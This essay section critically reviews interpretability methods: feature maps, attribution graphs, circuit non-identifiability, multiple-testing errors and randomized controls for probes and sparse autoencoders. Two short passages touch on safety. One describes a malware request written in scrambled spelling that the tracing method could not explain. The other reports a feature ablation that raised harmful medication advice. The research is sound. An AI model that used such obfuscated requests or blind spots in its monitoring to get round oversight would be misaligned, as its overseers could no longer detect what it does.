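Some researchers have gone further and judged the quality of features from a map. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ghanadian, Nejadgholi and Al Osman (2026) studied two versions of a model that detects suicidal ideation in online posts. They trained one on real posts and the other on a mixture of real posts and synthetic ones covering more topics. For each version, they mapped the 4,096 features of a sparse autoencoder and highlighted those that responded most, on average, to a topic such as immigration or family problems. In the version trained on the mixture, more features were highlighted, and they often formed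 compact regions. Ghanadian and colleagues took this as a sign that the features had become more specific to one concept.

A compact region is evidence that several features have similar directions, but it doesn't show that any of them responds to only one topic. A feature that responds almost equally to five topics would still get the color of the topic with the highest response. The researchers acknowledge that the clusters may depend on UMAP's settings, and they measured separation without the map as well. For each topic, they compared average feature activations on posts about the topic with those on unrelated posts. The cosine distance between the averages was larger in the version trained on the mixture for 11 of 13 topics. For relationship problems, it rose from 0.178 to 0.513.

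This is better evidence than the map, but the posts about each topic were synthetic and the unrelated posts were real. A model trained partly on synthetic posts may have become better at telling synthetic posts from real ones, which would increase the distance whatever the topic.

### When the map shows nothing

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, trained sparse autoencoders on Geneformer and scGPT, two models of gene activity in single cells. When Kendiukhov plotted the feature vectors with UMAP, every map was a structureless cloud.

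Kendiukhov's explanation is that the vectors are almost perpendicular. In Geneformer, each layer's dictionary has 4,608 vectors in 1,152 dimensions, and the mean cosine similarity between pairs was 0.0007. Positive and negative values cancel in that mean, but the mean absolute similarity was also low, at 0.033 to 0.040 across layers. Two unit vectors with a similarity of 0.04 are 1.386 apart, compared with 1.414 if they were perpendicular. Random directions in that many dimensions would have a mean absolute similarity of about 0.024, so the features were only slightly more aligned than chance.

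The explanation is plausible, but a mean similarity of 0.0007 doesn't establish it, because UMAP uses only each point's nearest neighbors. If every feature had a similarity of 0.8 to four others and averaged zero with the rest, the overall mean would also be about 0.0007 (4 × 0.8 / 4,607), but a map of those features should show many small clumps. The distribution of each feature's highest similarities would be a better test. A blank map is some evidence against large, well-separated clusters, though t-SNE has missed real clusters in other datasets, and UMAP may too.

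Kendiukhov then drew a different figure from different data. Two features are co-active if they are active at the same position in the input, where each position is a gene in a cell. For each pair, the study computed how much more often they were co-active than chance would predict:

PMI = log₂ [P(both active) / (P(first active) × P(second active))]

If two features are each active at 1 percent of positions, they would both be active at 0.01 percent of positions by chance. If they are both active at 0.08 percent, their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is log₂ 8, or 3. Kendiukhov linked pairs whose PMI was higher than expected from shuffled data, used an algorithm to divide the network into groups called modules, and drew it with a layout that pulls linked features together. In this figure, each module forms a coherent region.

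Changing the figure is legitimate if it is treated as changing the question, from which features point in similar directions to which are active together. Two features can point in unrelated directions and still be active together, just as "doctor" and "hospital" are different words that often occur in the same article. Co-activation is a property of the model running on data, and a researcher may care about it more than about the angles between vectors. The paper also reports the blank maps, which many researchers would have left out. Reporting them is more informative than trying UMAP settings until clusters appear.

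Neither the new figure nor the first one is evidence that features in a module have similar directions. The study measured this separately and found that average similarity was only 0.075 standard deviations higher within modules than between them. If the similarities are roughly normally distributed, a random pair of features from the same module is more similar than a random pair from different modules only about 52 percent of the time.

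The coherent regions also do not confirm that the modules are real. The algorithm found the modules by looking for densely linked groups, and the layout then pulled linked features together, so both reflect the same links. Kendiukhov also warns that each layer has only 6 to 12 modules covering 96 to 99.5 percent of its features, so almost any feature would end up in a module with others that have a known biological function.

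As a further check, Kendiukhov maps the features by how biological databases describe the genes that activate each one most. This map shows similar groups, which Kendiukhov calls independent validation, but it is only partly independent because features that are active on the same genes will tend to be co-active and to get the same descriptions. A stronger check would be to find the modules in one set of cells and see whether they recur in another. Testing whether the features themselves reflect anything the model learned requires a randomized control.

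### Measuring how good a map is

Researchers can measure many of these distortions because they still have the original data. The most direct measures compare a point's neighbors in that data with its neighbors on the map. Recall is the share of its original neighbors that are still close to it on the map, and precision is the share of points close to it on the map that were original neighbors. If a feature has ten original neighbors, and a circle around it on the map contains 20 other points, including eight of those neighbors, recall is 80 percent and precision is 40 percent.

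Low precision means the map places unrelated features close together, so a reader may see a group that doesn't exist. Low recall means it places related features far apart, as happened to the two features for music albums. If researchers compare the ten nearest points in the original space with the ten nearest on the map, the two measures are equal, so they can't distinguish these mistakes. An average can also hide a badly distorted region, so it helps to compute the measures for each point and color the map by the result.

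If a paper discusses how far apart groups are, the relevant measure is the correlation between distances in the original space and distances on the map. For a claim about clusters, researchers can compute the silhouette score in the original space and on the map, using the same groups for both. The map's score alone is not enough, because Bergam and colleagues prove that a map can have a perfect score of 1 when the score in the original space is close to zero.

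Researchers can also look for groups without a map. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sorts feature vectors into groups that each lie close to a shared low-dimensional subspace, such as a plane, first with the number of groups set to 512 and then with 768. Researchers still choose that number, but the result doesn't depend on how a map looks. They can then use a map to illustrate the groups they found.

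Even a map with perfect recall of nearest neighbors can mislead readers when the original neighbors are hardly closer than other features. If a feature's nearest neighbor has a cosine similarity of 0.05, the distance between them is 1.378, only 2.5 percent less than if they were perpendicular. At a similarity of 0.8, the distance is 0.63. UMAP gives the link to a nearest neighbor full weight in both cases and may draw the two pairs equally close. Printing the similarities of each feature's nearest neighbors beside the map would let readers tell the two cases apart.

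## How much of a model's computation does an attribution graph show?

An attribution graph shows how some of a model's features influence one another while the model produces a single output. Researchers build it from an approximation of the model, discard most of the influences they compute, and group what remains by hand. The finished diagram therefore covers only part of the computation, though interventions can give good evidence that this part is real.

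Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build attribution graphs. A second Anthropic paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applies them to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then a small commercial model. One of its prompts is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The model might first work out that the state is Texas and then recall its capital, or it might have memorized the answer from a similar sentence.

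### From the model to the diagram

Language models alternate between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which process the information at each token. The researchers trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder, called a cross-layer transcoder, to predict the MLP layers' outputs from their inputs. Each of its features reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. The transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features.

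Replacing a model's MLP layers with the transcoder gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50 percent of test prompts. The test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80 percent confidence, so these were fairly hard cases. The transcoder's reconstruction error was about 11.5 percent for this model and 21.7 percent for Haiku.

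To study a single prompt, the researchers add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the original model's. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others, at their original values. The corrected replacement then matches the original exactly on that prompt. Even a bad transcoder would produce this match, so it is no evidence that the two models work in the same way. Whatever the features fail to capture ends up in the error terms, which nobody can interpret.

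The graph's nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the likely outputs. An arrow from one feature to another has the weight

A = a × w

where a is the first feature's activation and w is the strength of its direct connection to the second. Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature. The arrow's weight is 2. If the other arrows into "say Austin" have weights of 1.5 and −0.5, its total input is 3.

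An attribution graph leaves out inactive features, even when their inactivity explains the output. In Haiku, "can't answer" features are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. A graph of the model answering a question about Michael Jordan would omit the suppressed features unless a researcher thought to add them.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers prune the graph. They first convert each arrow into a share of its target's input, ignoring minus signs, which gives 50, 37.5 and 12.5 percent in the example. A path's influence is the product of the shares along it, and a node's influence is the sum of the influences of all paths from it to the output. By default, the researchers keep the nodes that account for about 80 percent of the total influence, and then the arrows that account for about 98 percent of the influence in the remaining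 graph. This typically leaves one in ten nodes and one in 500 arrows.

Ameisen and colleagues call these thresholds arbitrary. They measure how the choice of thresholds affects completeness, which is the influence-weighted share of the nodes' input that comes from nodes in the graph rather than from error terms or pruned nodes. For one prompt, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87. The default setting left 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70, and a stricter one left 27 nodes and 0.58.

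A stricter measure, the replacement score, counts only influence that can be traced from the prompt to the output. In another example, completeness was 0.80 but the replacement score was 0.61. Gaps compound along a path. If error terms supply 20 percent of the input at each of two steps, only 64 percent of the influence can be traced through both.

A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes, so the researchers sort features with similar roles into labeled groups called supernodes. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method could produce all the groupings they needed. The groups for the Dallas prompt include "Dallas", "capital", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Grouping hides differences between the features in a group. One of the "Texas" features, for example, is active on text about law and government in Texas.

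The labels can also be wrong. In a study of addition, the researchers labeled one feature as being for sums that end in 5, when it was actually for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. They could correct such mistakes by plotting each feature's activation for every pair of numbers from 0 to 99, but nobody can make an equivalent plot for features related to refusing requests.

Finally, the researchers arrange the groups with the prompt at the bottom and the answer at the top. In the full graphs for Haiku, a node's height depends on the longest path to it from the prompt, so its height doesn't show which layer it belongs to. The researchers also merge the error terms at each token into one, which hides the layers where the errors arise.

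In the finished diagram, "Dallas" leads to "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together lead to "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues call such diagrams "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications". They got satisfying insight from the graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their case studies come from these successes.

### Checking the Dallas graph

The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by intervening on Haiku itself. They chose the groups and labels before measuring the effects, so they could not adjust either to fit the results.

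Pushing the "Dallas" features to negative values made the "Texas" and "say Austin" features less active but barely changed "say a capital". The model then named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" instead made "say a capital" less active but barely changed "Texas". These results fit a diagram with separate paths for the state and for the instruction to name a capital.

Lindsey and colleagues also ran the prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" to find features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features in the original prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is the best evidence for the intermediate step, because a memorized link from Dallas to Austin would not explain why changing the state produces that state's capital. The experiment doesn't show how much the model normally relies on the step. The graph also has direct arrows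 from "Dallas" to "Austin", and they conclude that the model uses two-step reasoning and a shortcut in parallel.

Some of the agreement between graphs and interventions is automatic. With attention fixed, suppressing a feature nearly always has the predicted effect on the features it feeds directly, because the experiment uses the same connections as the graph. The effects further along and the change in the model's answer are more informative. To change an answer, the researchers often had to push features well below zero, and in the methods paper they typically reported the layer where the intervention worked best.

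Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs more broadly by removing features one at a time on 20 prompts. The graphs' estimates of how much one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. They also disturbed the 18-layer model and its replacement in the same way. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but they diverged considerably over subsequent layers. A graph therefore predicts effects in nearby layers better than effects in distant ones.

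### What the arrows, boxes and order suggest

Readers tend to take an arrow to mean that one thing causes another. This is true in the corrected replacement model, where the arrows into a feature add up to its input. For the original model, an arrow is a hypothesis, and even a correct hypothesis may leave out the interesting part of the computation.

Attribution graphs treat attention as given, so they can't show why a model attended to a particular word. Suppose a prompt mentions Aunt Sally and ends with "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". Haiku's graph traces the answer "Sally" to "Sally" in the prompt. The model probably attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it, but the graph doesn't show this. Similarly, the graph for a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt, without showing how the model identified 1945 as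 correct.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extends the graphs to explain attention patterns in terms of features. This adds a lot of detail, because a single arrow can depend on dozens of attention components (*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025). Draye, Lei and colleagues retrained models to use less than half a percent of their attention connections with little loss of performance, which made the arrows easier to explain. But the explanation applies to the retrained model, and the original may work differently.

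A diagram with half a dozen boxes also looks complete, but the method gives no reason to think it is. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not measure how much of the output their simplified diagrams explain, because the diagrams leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features indicating that a prompt is about math. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) reports figures for a similar diagram, made by hand for the Dallas prompt in Gemma 2 2B. It has 21 features in five groups, with a completeness score of 0.70 and a replacement score of 0.30. The replacement score is the stricter measure, and it means that 70 percent of the influence passes through something outside the boxes.

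Some graphs leave out the part of the computation that matters. When Haiku refused a request for malware, written in scrambled spelling and capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace the refusal back to those words. Lindsey and colleagues warn that if their method found no problem in a model, this would be only modest evidence that the model is safe.

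Influence runs from earlier layers to later ones, and the California experiment supports the order of the two steps in the Dallas graph. But several paths usually operate in parallel, so the order of the boxes can make the model's reasoning look more sequential than it is. The number of boxes on a path is also a poor measure of the number of steps in the model. For one analogy about capitals, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer. In the graph made with per-layer transcoders, one path of length seven consisted entirely of features for Copenhagen, which the cross-layer transcoder had collapsed into its first layer. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this collapsing makes graphs easier to read but may hide steps that the model takes.

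### More than one circuit can fit

A circuit is a part of a network responsible for some behavior. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one circuit explains a given behavior. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit.

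Researchers found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit could be interpreted in about 536 ways as a combination of logical operations. For example, a neuron that adds two inputs, each 0 or 1, has an activation of 0 if both are 0, 1 if only one is 1, and 2 if both are 1. The neuron computes OR if we count any activation above 0 as "true", and AND if we count only 2 as "true". Either interpretation is valid if the rest of the circuit is consistent with it.

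The researchers took two different algorithms for XOR and, for each one, looked for places in the network where changing an activation had the effect expected under that algorithm. They found a total of 159 placements where the effects matched perfectly, including some for each algorithm, so the interventions did not show which algorithm the network used.

The problem grew with network size. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, but no network in the size experiment had just one interpretation. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

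These counts probably exaggerate the disagreement, because two circuits can differ by a single unimportant neuron. Méloux and colleagues also acknowledge that their networks are very different from large language models, but they argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at scale should show why. Having several explanations may matter little to someone who only wants to predict or control a model, since they could all work equally well for that.

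Attribution graphs only appear to avoid the problem. The procedure produces one graph for each transcoder and set of thresholds, but a different transcoder can produce a different graph, as the Copenhagen example shows. The Dallas experiments are good evidence that Haiku uses information about Texas to choose its answer, but much weaker evidence that the features in the diagram are the only correct way to describe how it does so.

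### Can software read the graphs?

Annotating a graph by hand can take one or two hours, and two researchers may group the same features differently. Three systems from 2026 automate this work.

In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used a language model to describe each feature from its top-activating examples and then sort the descriptions into groups. This cost about 5 to 60 cents per graph. They compared the results with 15 graphs that people had annotated. In one test, a language model read a group's description and tried to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to the group. It was right 81 to 83 percent of the time for automatic groups similar in size to the human ones, and 67 percent of the time for the human groups. This test measures how coherent a group is, but not whether the group plays the role in the graph that its label suggests.

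For 97 of 100 questions like the Dallas one, the system found a group of features for the intermediate state or country. Suppressing that group generally made the right answer less likely, so the groups affect the output. But the language model that forms the groups is also given the prompt and the likely answers, and it may use these to form the Texas group. Hiding the prompt would show how much the grouping depends on the features.

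Birardi and Paulo use fixed rules instead. Their system runs each feature on a few related prompts and groups features by the words on which they are most active. For the Dallas prompt in Gemma 2 2B, it grouped 458 of 1,182 features, and its diagram had a replacement score of 0.53, compared with 0.30 for the human one. They then tried to make the model answer "Austin" to questions about the other 49 states. The automatic groups succeeded for 40 states, the human groups for 38 and random sets of features for none. The automatic groups explained more of the influence but gave hardly any more control. The comparison is only partial, because the "human" condition used human groups for Texas but automatic ones for the other states.

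This test is stricter than Anthropic's in that attention was free to change, but more lenient in that a swap counted as a success if any of several combinations of groups worked. The success rate varied by subject, from 73 percent for swaps among all the states to 19 percent for questions about painters.

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups ordinary neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that respond to the same words in the prompt and promote the same outputs. Language models then write labels for the groups. Setting a group labeled "Dallas Texas" to zero lowered the probability of "Austin" from 96.5 to 52.7 percent. The models' labels predicted which words drive a group about as well as an expert's labels did (0.77 compared with 0.78) and predicted the group's effect on the output better (0.81 compared with 0.65). However, the system could choose the best of 20 candidate labels, and a language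 model did the scoring.

They also studied a prompt that sometimes led the model to give harmful advice about medication. Setting one group, active on the word "pills", to zero raised the rate of harmful answers from 28 to 88 percent. This is a more useful demonstration than another Dallas graph because the researchers did not already know which steps to expect.

All three systems make the grouping easier to repeat, but they still depend on human judgment. Arora and colleagues chose the number of groups by hand, and Birardi and Paulo adjusted their rules on pilot examples. Patel and colleagues wrote the criteria that a language model used to search 1,000 graphs, then reviewed the ten it selected and found two interesting. Other work, such as *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), still relies on human experts to derive the final circuit from the graph.

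Automatic annotation also can't recover what the earlier steps removed, such as inactive features, and it can lose further information. When Patel and colleagues tried their system on arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to show the structure that researchers had already found by hand.

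## Would the same picture appear if there were nothing to find?

In 2009, Bennett, Baird and colleagues scanned a dead salmon and found what looked like brain activity. *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon* describes the experiment, which they first presented as a conference poster. They showed the fish 48 photographs of people in social situations, asked it what emotion each person was feeling, and compared scans taken during the photographs with scans taken during rest. A common analysis marked a cluster of 81 cubic millimeters in the brain cavity as active, along with a smaller region in the spinal column.

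A typical scan contains about 130,000 small blocks called voxels, and the analysis tests each one separately. At the threshold of 0.001 that Bennett and colleagues used, noise alone would make about 130 voxels look active if the tests were independent. When they corrected for the number of tests, no voxel in the salmon looked active, even at relaxed thresholds. They also surveyed five journals for 2008 and found no such correction in 143 of 490 brain-scan studies.

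The same arithmetic applies to neural networks. Suppose a researcher takes 50 measurements in each of 12 layers and tests whether each is related to some property of the input. With 600 independent tests at the 5 percent level, about 30 will come out positive by chance, and a grid with 30 colored cells looks like a discovery. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here the threshold becomes 0.05/600, or about 0.00008, which keeps the chance of any false positive below 5 percent.

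The salmon is also an example of a more general check, in which a researcher runs the whole analysis on something known to contain nothing of interest and sees whether it still produces a finding. For a neural network, this usually means a randomized control.

The salmon paper's only figure shows the active regions before the correction. Readers learn only from the text that the correction removed them. Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) write in *Go Figure* that people often cite the study as proof that brain scans are unreliable, although its point was that researchers should use a correction that works. *Go Figure* recommends showing the results before and after correction side by side.

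### Saliency maps of random networks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues used randomization to test pictures that highlight which pixels mattered to a network's classification. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random values, layer by layer from last to first, and redrew the map at each stage. In another, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorized more than 95 percent of them. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. A map that explains what a network has learned should change substantially in both tests.

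Maps of the plain gradient passed the randomization test, and so did GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values while computing the gradient, failed because its maps hardly changed even when every layer was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without using a trained network. People can easily mistake an outline of a bird for an explanation of why a network classified an image as "bird", because they expect the classification to depend on that part of the image.

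Some methods gave a mixed result, including one that multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. The shape of a bird was still visible in its map after Adebayo and colleagues had randomized several blocks of layers, although the signs no longer matched the original. Suppose an image has four pixels with values of 0, 0, 1 and 1, and the last two belong to the object. If the trained network's gradients are 2, −1, 3 and −2, the map is 0, 0, 3, −2. If a random network's gradients are −1, 4, −2 and 1, the map is 0, 0, −2, 1. Both maps are blank on the background and marked on the object, and a figure that shows only the size of each value hides the flipped signs.

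*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the results of these tests depend on the images used. In a photograph of a single object, a good explanation and an edge detector will both highlight the object, so a similarity between their maps is not very informative. The study used images with more than one object, only one of which determined the label. On these images, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the correct object in trained networks, and its maps looked different from those of a random network.

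The 2018 result is still a good reason not to trust Guided Backpropagation's maps of ordinary photographs, but it doesn't show that the method is always insensitive to the network. Researchers should run controls on inputs where right and wrong explanations would look different.

### Features in random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they compared the trained model with three random versions. One was the model before training. In the other two, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. One of these two kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens when they enter the model.

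They also ran the trained model on noise, giving every occurrence of a token a new random vector. This removed all information about the text, so features should have been impossible to label correctly.

For each autoencoder, Heap and colleagues had a language model label 100 randomly chosen features and computed automated interpretability scores, mainly with the fuzzing method. In the largest model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while scores for the noise condition were near chance. The gap between trained and random versions was larger in small models. This is consistent with an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that the scores distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one.

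A model with random weights can still have interpretable features. The word "bridge" enters the model as the same vector every time, and even random layers tend to turn that vector into similar activations. A sparse autoencoder can learn a feature for those activations. The feature's dashboard would show passages with "bridge" shaded in each one, and the label "the word 'bridge'" would predict the feature's activations well. The dashboard would be accurate, but it would not show that the model had learned anything about bridges.

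A little algebra makes the explanation more precise. Suppose that an input vector is

x = Dz + noise

where z is a list of mostly zeros that records which properties are present, and D contains a direction for each property. A random layer that multiplies x by a matrix W produces (WD)z plus altered noise. The list z is unchanged, and only the directions are different, so the result is still a sparse sum that an autoencoder can look for. Real layers do more than multiply by a matrix. In experiments with toy data, Heap and colleagues found signs that random networks may even make their inputs sparser, but they leave open which effect explains the language-model results.

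They did find one clear difference between the trained and random models. For each feature, they measured how widely its activation was spread over different tokens:

H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on each token. With logarithms to base 2, H is 0 for a feature that is active on only one token and 3 for a feature spread evenly over eight. In trained models, H rose in later layers, as one would expect if features there were more abstract. In random models, H was generally lower and did not rise in later layers. But H was also high in the noise condition, so a high H alone does not show that a feature is good.

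Heap and colleagues stress that their result concerns average scores and doesn't show that features from trained models are meaningless. Random networks tend to preserve individual tokens, but that would not explain a feature like the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, which was active across languages and on photographs.

### From a control to a p-value

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) demonstrates the problem on a version of BERT with entirely random weights. The researchers ran 300 film reviews through the network, averaged the activations for each review, and found the main directions of variation in each layer. They then tested whether a review's position along each direction correlated with its sentiment. Some correlations were significant at the 5 percent level. The researchers deliberately did not correct for multiple tests, and they expect that doing so would remove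 these results.

In the second part of the demonstration, a probe, which is a simple classifier trained on activations, predicted with better than chance accuracy whether reviews were positive. This result is harder to dismiss, because correcting for multiple tests does not help when the probe's success is genuine. Even in a random network, reviews that contain "awful" tend to produce different activations from those that contain "wonderful". The probe can pick up this difference even though the network has not learned anything about sentiment.

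The appropriate comparison is therefore with random networks rather than with guessing:

1. Analyze the trained network and compute a score, such as the accuracy of a probe.
2. Randomize the network's weights B times, repeating the whole analysis each time.
3. Count the random networks that score at least as high as the trained one, and call this number k.
4. Compute p = (1 + k) / (B + 1).

With 99 re-randomized networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/100, or 0.01, which occurs when none of them matches the trained network. If four match it, the p-value is 0.05.

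The researchers then used 100 random networks to test three kinds of probe. On 1,000 sentences from film reviews, probes for sentiment did much better than guessing in every layer of trained BERT, but they did not do significantly better in any layer than probes on the random networks. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, did significantly better than those on the random networks only in the middle layers.

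The third kind of probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names in Pythia-160M. This time, the random networks kept the trained embeddings. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45 percent of the variation in location, and passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38 percent by the last layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the embeddings alone, and by the last layer they did clearly better than the random ones. The later layers do seem to add information about geography, but a researcher who compared the probe only with guessing would have greatly overestimated how much.

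The sentiment result doesn't show that BERT has learned nothing about sentiment. A nonsignificant difference can still be real, and the trained network's advantage tended to grow in later layers. Most reviews can be classified from individual words, so a harder task, in which word order reverses the meaning, might separate trained networks from random ones.

*The Dead Salmons* divides failures of interpretability into four types:

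- Estimation error occurs when a result changes with the random seed, the data or the settings, or when researchers don't correct for the number of tests.
- Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the kind considered fits the network poorly.
- Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well, as happened with the circuits for XOR.
- A mismatch between measure and claim occurs when, for example, researchers show that a probe can decode sentiment and conclude that the network computes it.

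Randomized controls are most useful against the last type. They don't solve non-identifiability, because an explanation can fit the trained network better than any explanation fits a random network and still be one of thousands that fit the trained network equally well.

### Autoencoders with random parts

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which computes how strongly each feature is active, and a decoder, which contains the dictionary vectors. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) restricts one of these parts and leaves the language model intact. It reports that the restricted autoencoders match fully trained ones on automated interpretability (0.87 vs. 0.90), probing (0.69 vs. 0.72) and editing (0.73 vs. 0.72).

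The probing score measures how accurately a single feature identifies a concept, such as a person's profession or the language of a text. The editing score measures whether changing features can alter one fact without disturbing others. A good edit might change the model's answer about which country Paris is in to Japan, while its answer about which language Parisians speak stays French.

Korznikov and colleagues used three restricted autoencoders as baselines. In the frozen decoder, the dictionary vectors are random and never change. In the soft-frozen decoder, they start random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. In the frozen encoder, random weights determine which inputs activate each feature, and training can adjust only the activation threshold and the decoder.

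The headline scores came from more than one baseline. The table gives averages over three training runs for one type of autoencoder, BatchTopK, on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B.

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

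The headline score for probing comes from the frozen decoder, while those for interpretability and editing come from the soft-frozen one. The frozen decoder scored 0.55 on editing, but an edit that did nothing would score 0.5. The score averages how often the target fact changes, which would be 0 for such an edit, and how often other facts stay the same, which would be 1. Measured from 0.5, the frozen decoder achieved only about a quarter of the trained autoencoder's improvement.

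The soft-frozen decoder did match the trained one at editing, but it isn't really random. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows each vector to move up to about 37 degrees from its starting direction. A vector at that limit can be written as

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where r is the random start and u is any direction perpendicular to it. Training can choose u. Two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 in size, while a soft-frozen vector can reach about 0.6 with almost any direction that would be useful.

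Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any given true feature lying within the permitted range of some dictionary vector is less than 1 in 10³¹⁵. An exact match is therefore practically impossible, but a vector can carry a lot of information about a feature without matching it exactly.

Their results suggest that this freedom to move matters. When they reduced the limit from 37 degrees to 26 and then 18, the editing score fell from 0.728 to 0.712 and then 0.681. With no movement and the same kind of random start, it was 0.562. The variance explained fell from 0.785 to 0.430 over the same range. Probing showed no such trend, which makes sense because it uses only the features' activations, and the encoder computes those.

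The interpretability score also depends on when features are active. Both decoder baselines still train their encoders, so they are weak controls for this score. The frozen encoder is a stricter control. Only about 30 percent of its features scored above 0.7, whereas the trained autoencoder averaged 0.90. Still, that is a strikingly high share for features with random encoders. Bolukbasi and colleagues likewise found apparent patterns in the top examples for random directions in BERT.

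The word "match" is also too strong for many of the other comparisons. Across two models, three layers and two types of autoencoder, the trained version was significantly better than a baseline in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. The remaining comparisons, with only three training runs each, are weak evidence of no difference.

### A test with known features

Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial activations whose true features they knew. They created 3,200 random feature directions in a space of 100 dimensions and added about 20 of them together to make each activation. Some features were much more common than others, as in real models. They gave each autoencoder the correct number of features and level of sparsity.

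All four types of autoencoder explained about 71 percent of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 percent.

An autoencoder can miss so many features and still reconstruct the data fairly well partly because some features are much more common than others. In the distribution that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8 percent of features account for about 55 percent of activations, so an autoencoder that finds only these will explain much of the variance. But someone looking for a rare feature, such as one related to a dangerous behavior, would probably not find it.

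Frequency isn't the whole explanation. In an easier test with 3,200 equally common features, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them. BatchTopK recovered 3 while explaining about 67 percent of the variance. The features could therefore be found, and BatchTopK reconstructed the data reasonably well while missing almost all of them.

The exact percentages may not apply to language models. The artificial features were more crowded, with a typical cosine similarity of about 0.1 between two random directions, compared with 0.02 in Gemma's larger space. TopK's advantage also seems specific to the artificial data, since restricted versions of TopK were still competitive with the trained one on real activations. But the test is clear evidence that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that an autoencoder has found the right features.

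### Are the features at fault, or the scores?

The comparisons on real models are mainly evidence against the scores. If an autoencoder with random parts scores nearly as well as a trained one, a high score doesn't show that training found meaningful features. The trained features could still be better in ways the score doesn't measure. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a verdict against sparse autoencoders.

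Some evidence also counts against the features, including the results on artificial data. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on different amounts of data and matched their features one to one with those of an autoencoder trained on 500 million tokens. For BatchTopK on Gemma 2 2B, only 2 percent of features matched closely after training on 5 million tokens, and 29 percent after 50 million. Yet even with the smallest amount of data, reconstruction and probing scores were close to those of the 500-million-token autoencoder, and interpretability scores were sometimes higher.

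Two dictionaries can therefore score about equally well but share few features. Some unmatched features may still be real, because two autoencoders may divide the same information differently, as the larger dictionaries did with San Francisco.

Korznikov and colleagues also compared pictures from trained and random autoencoders for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. For each feature, they showed images that activated it at four strengths. In two of the four layers, some trained features had clearer themes than the random ones, but in the other two, many trained features were ambiguous. The comparison was informal, so it is only weak evidence of what a blind study might find.

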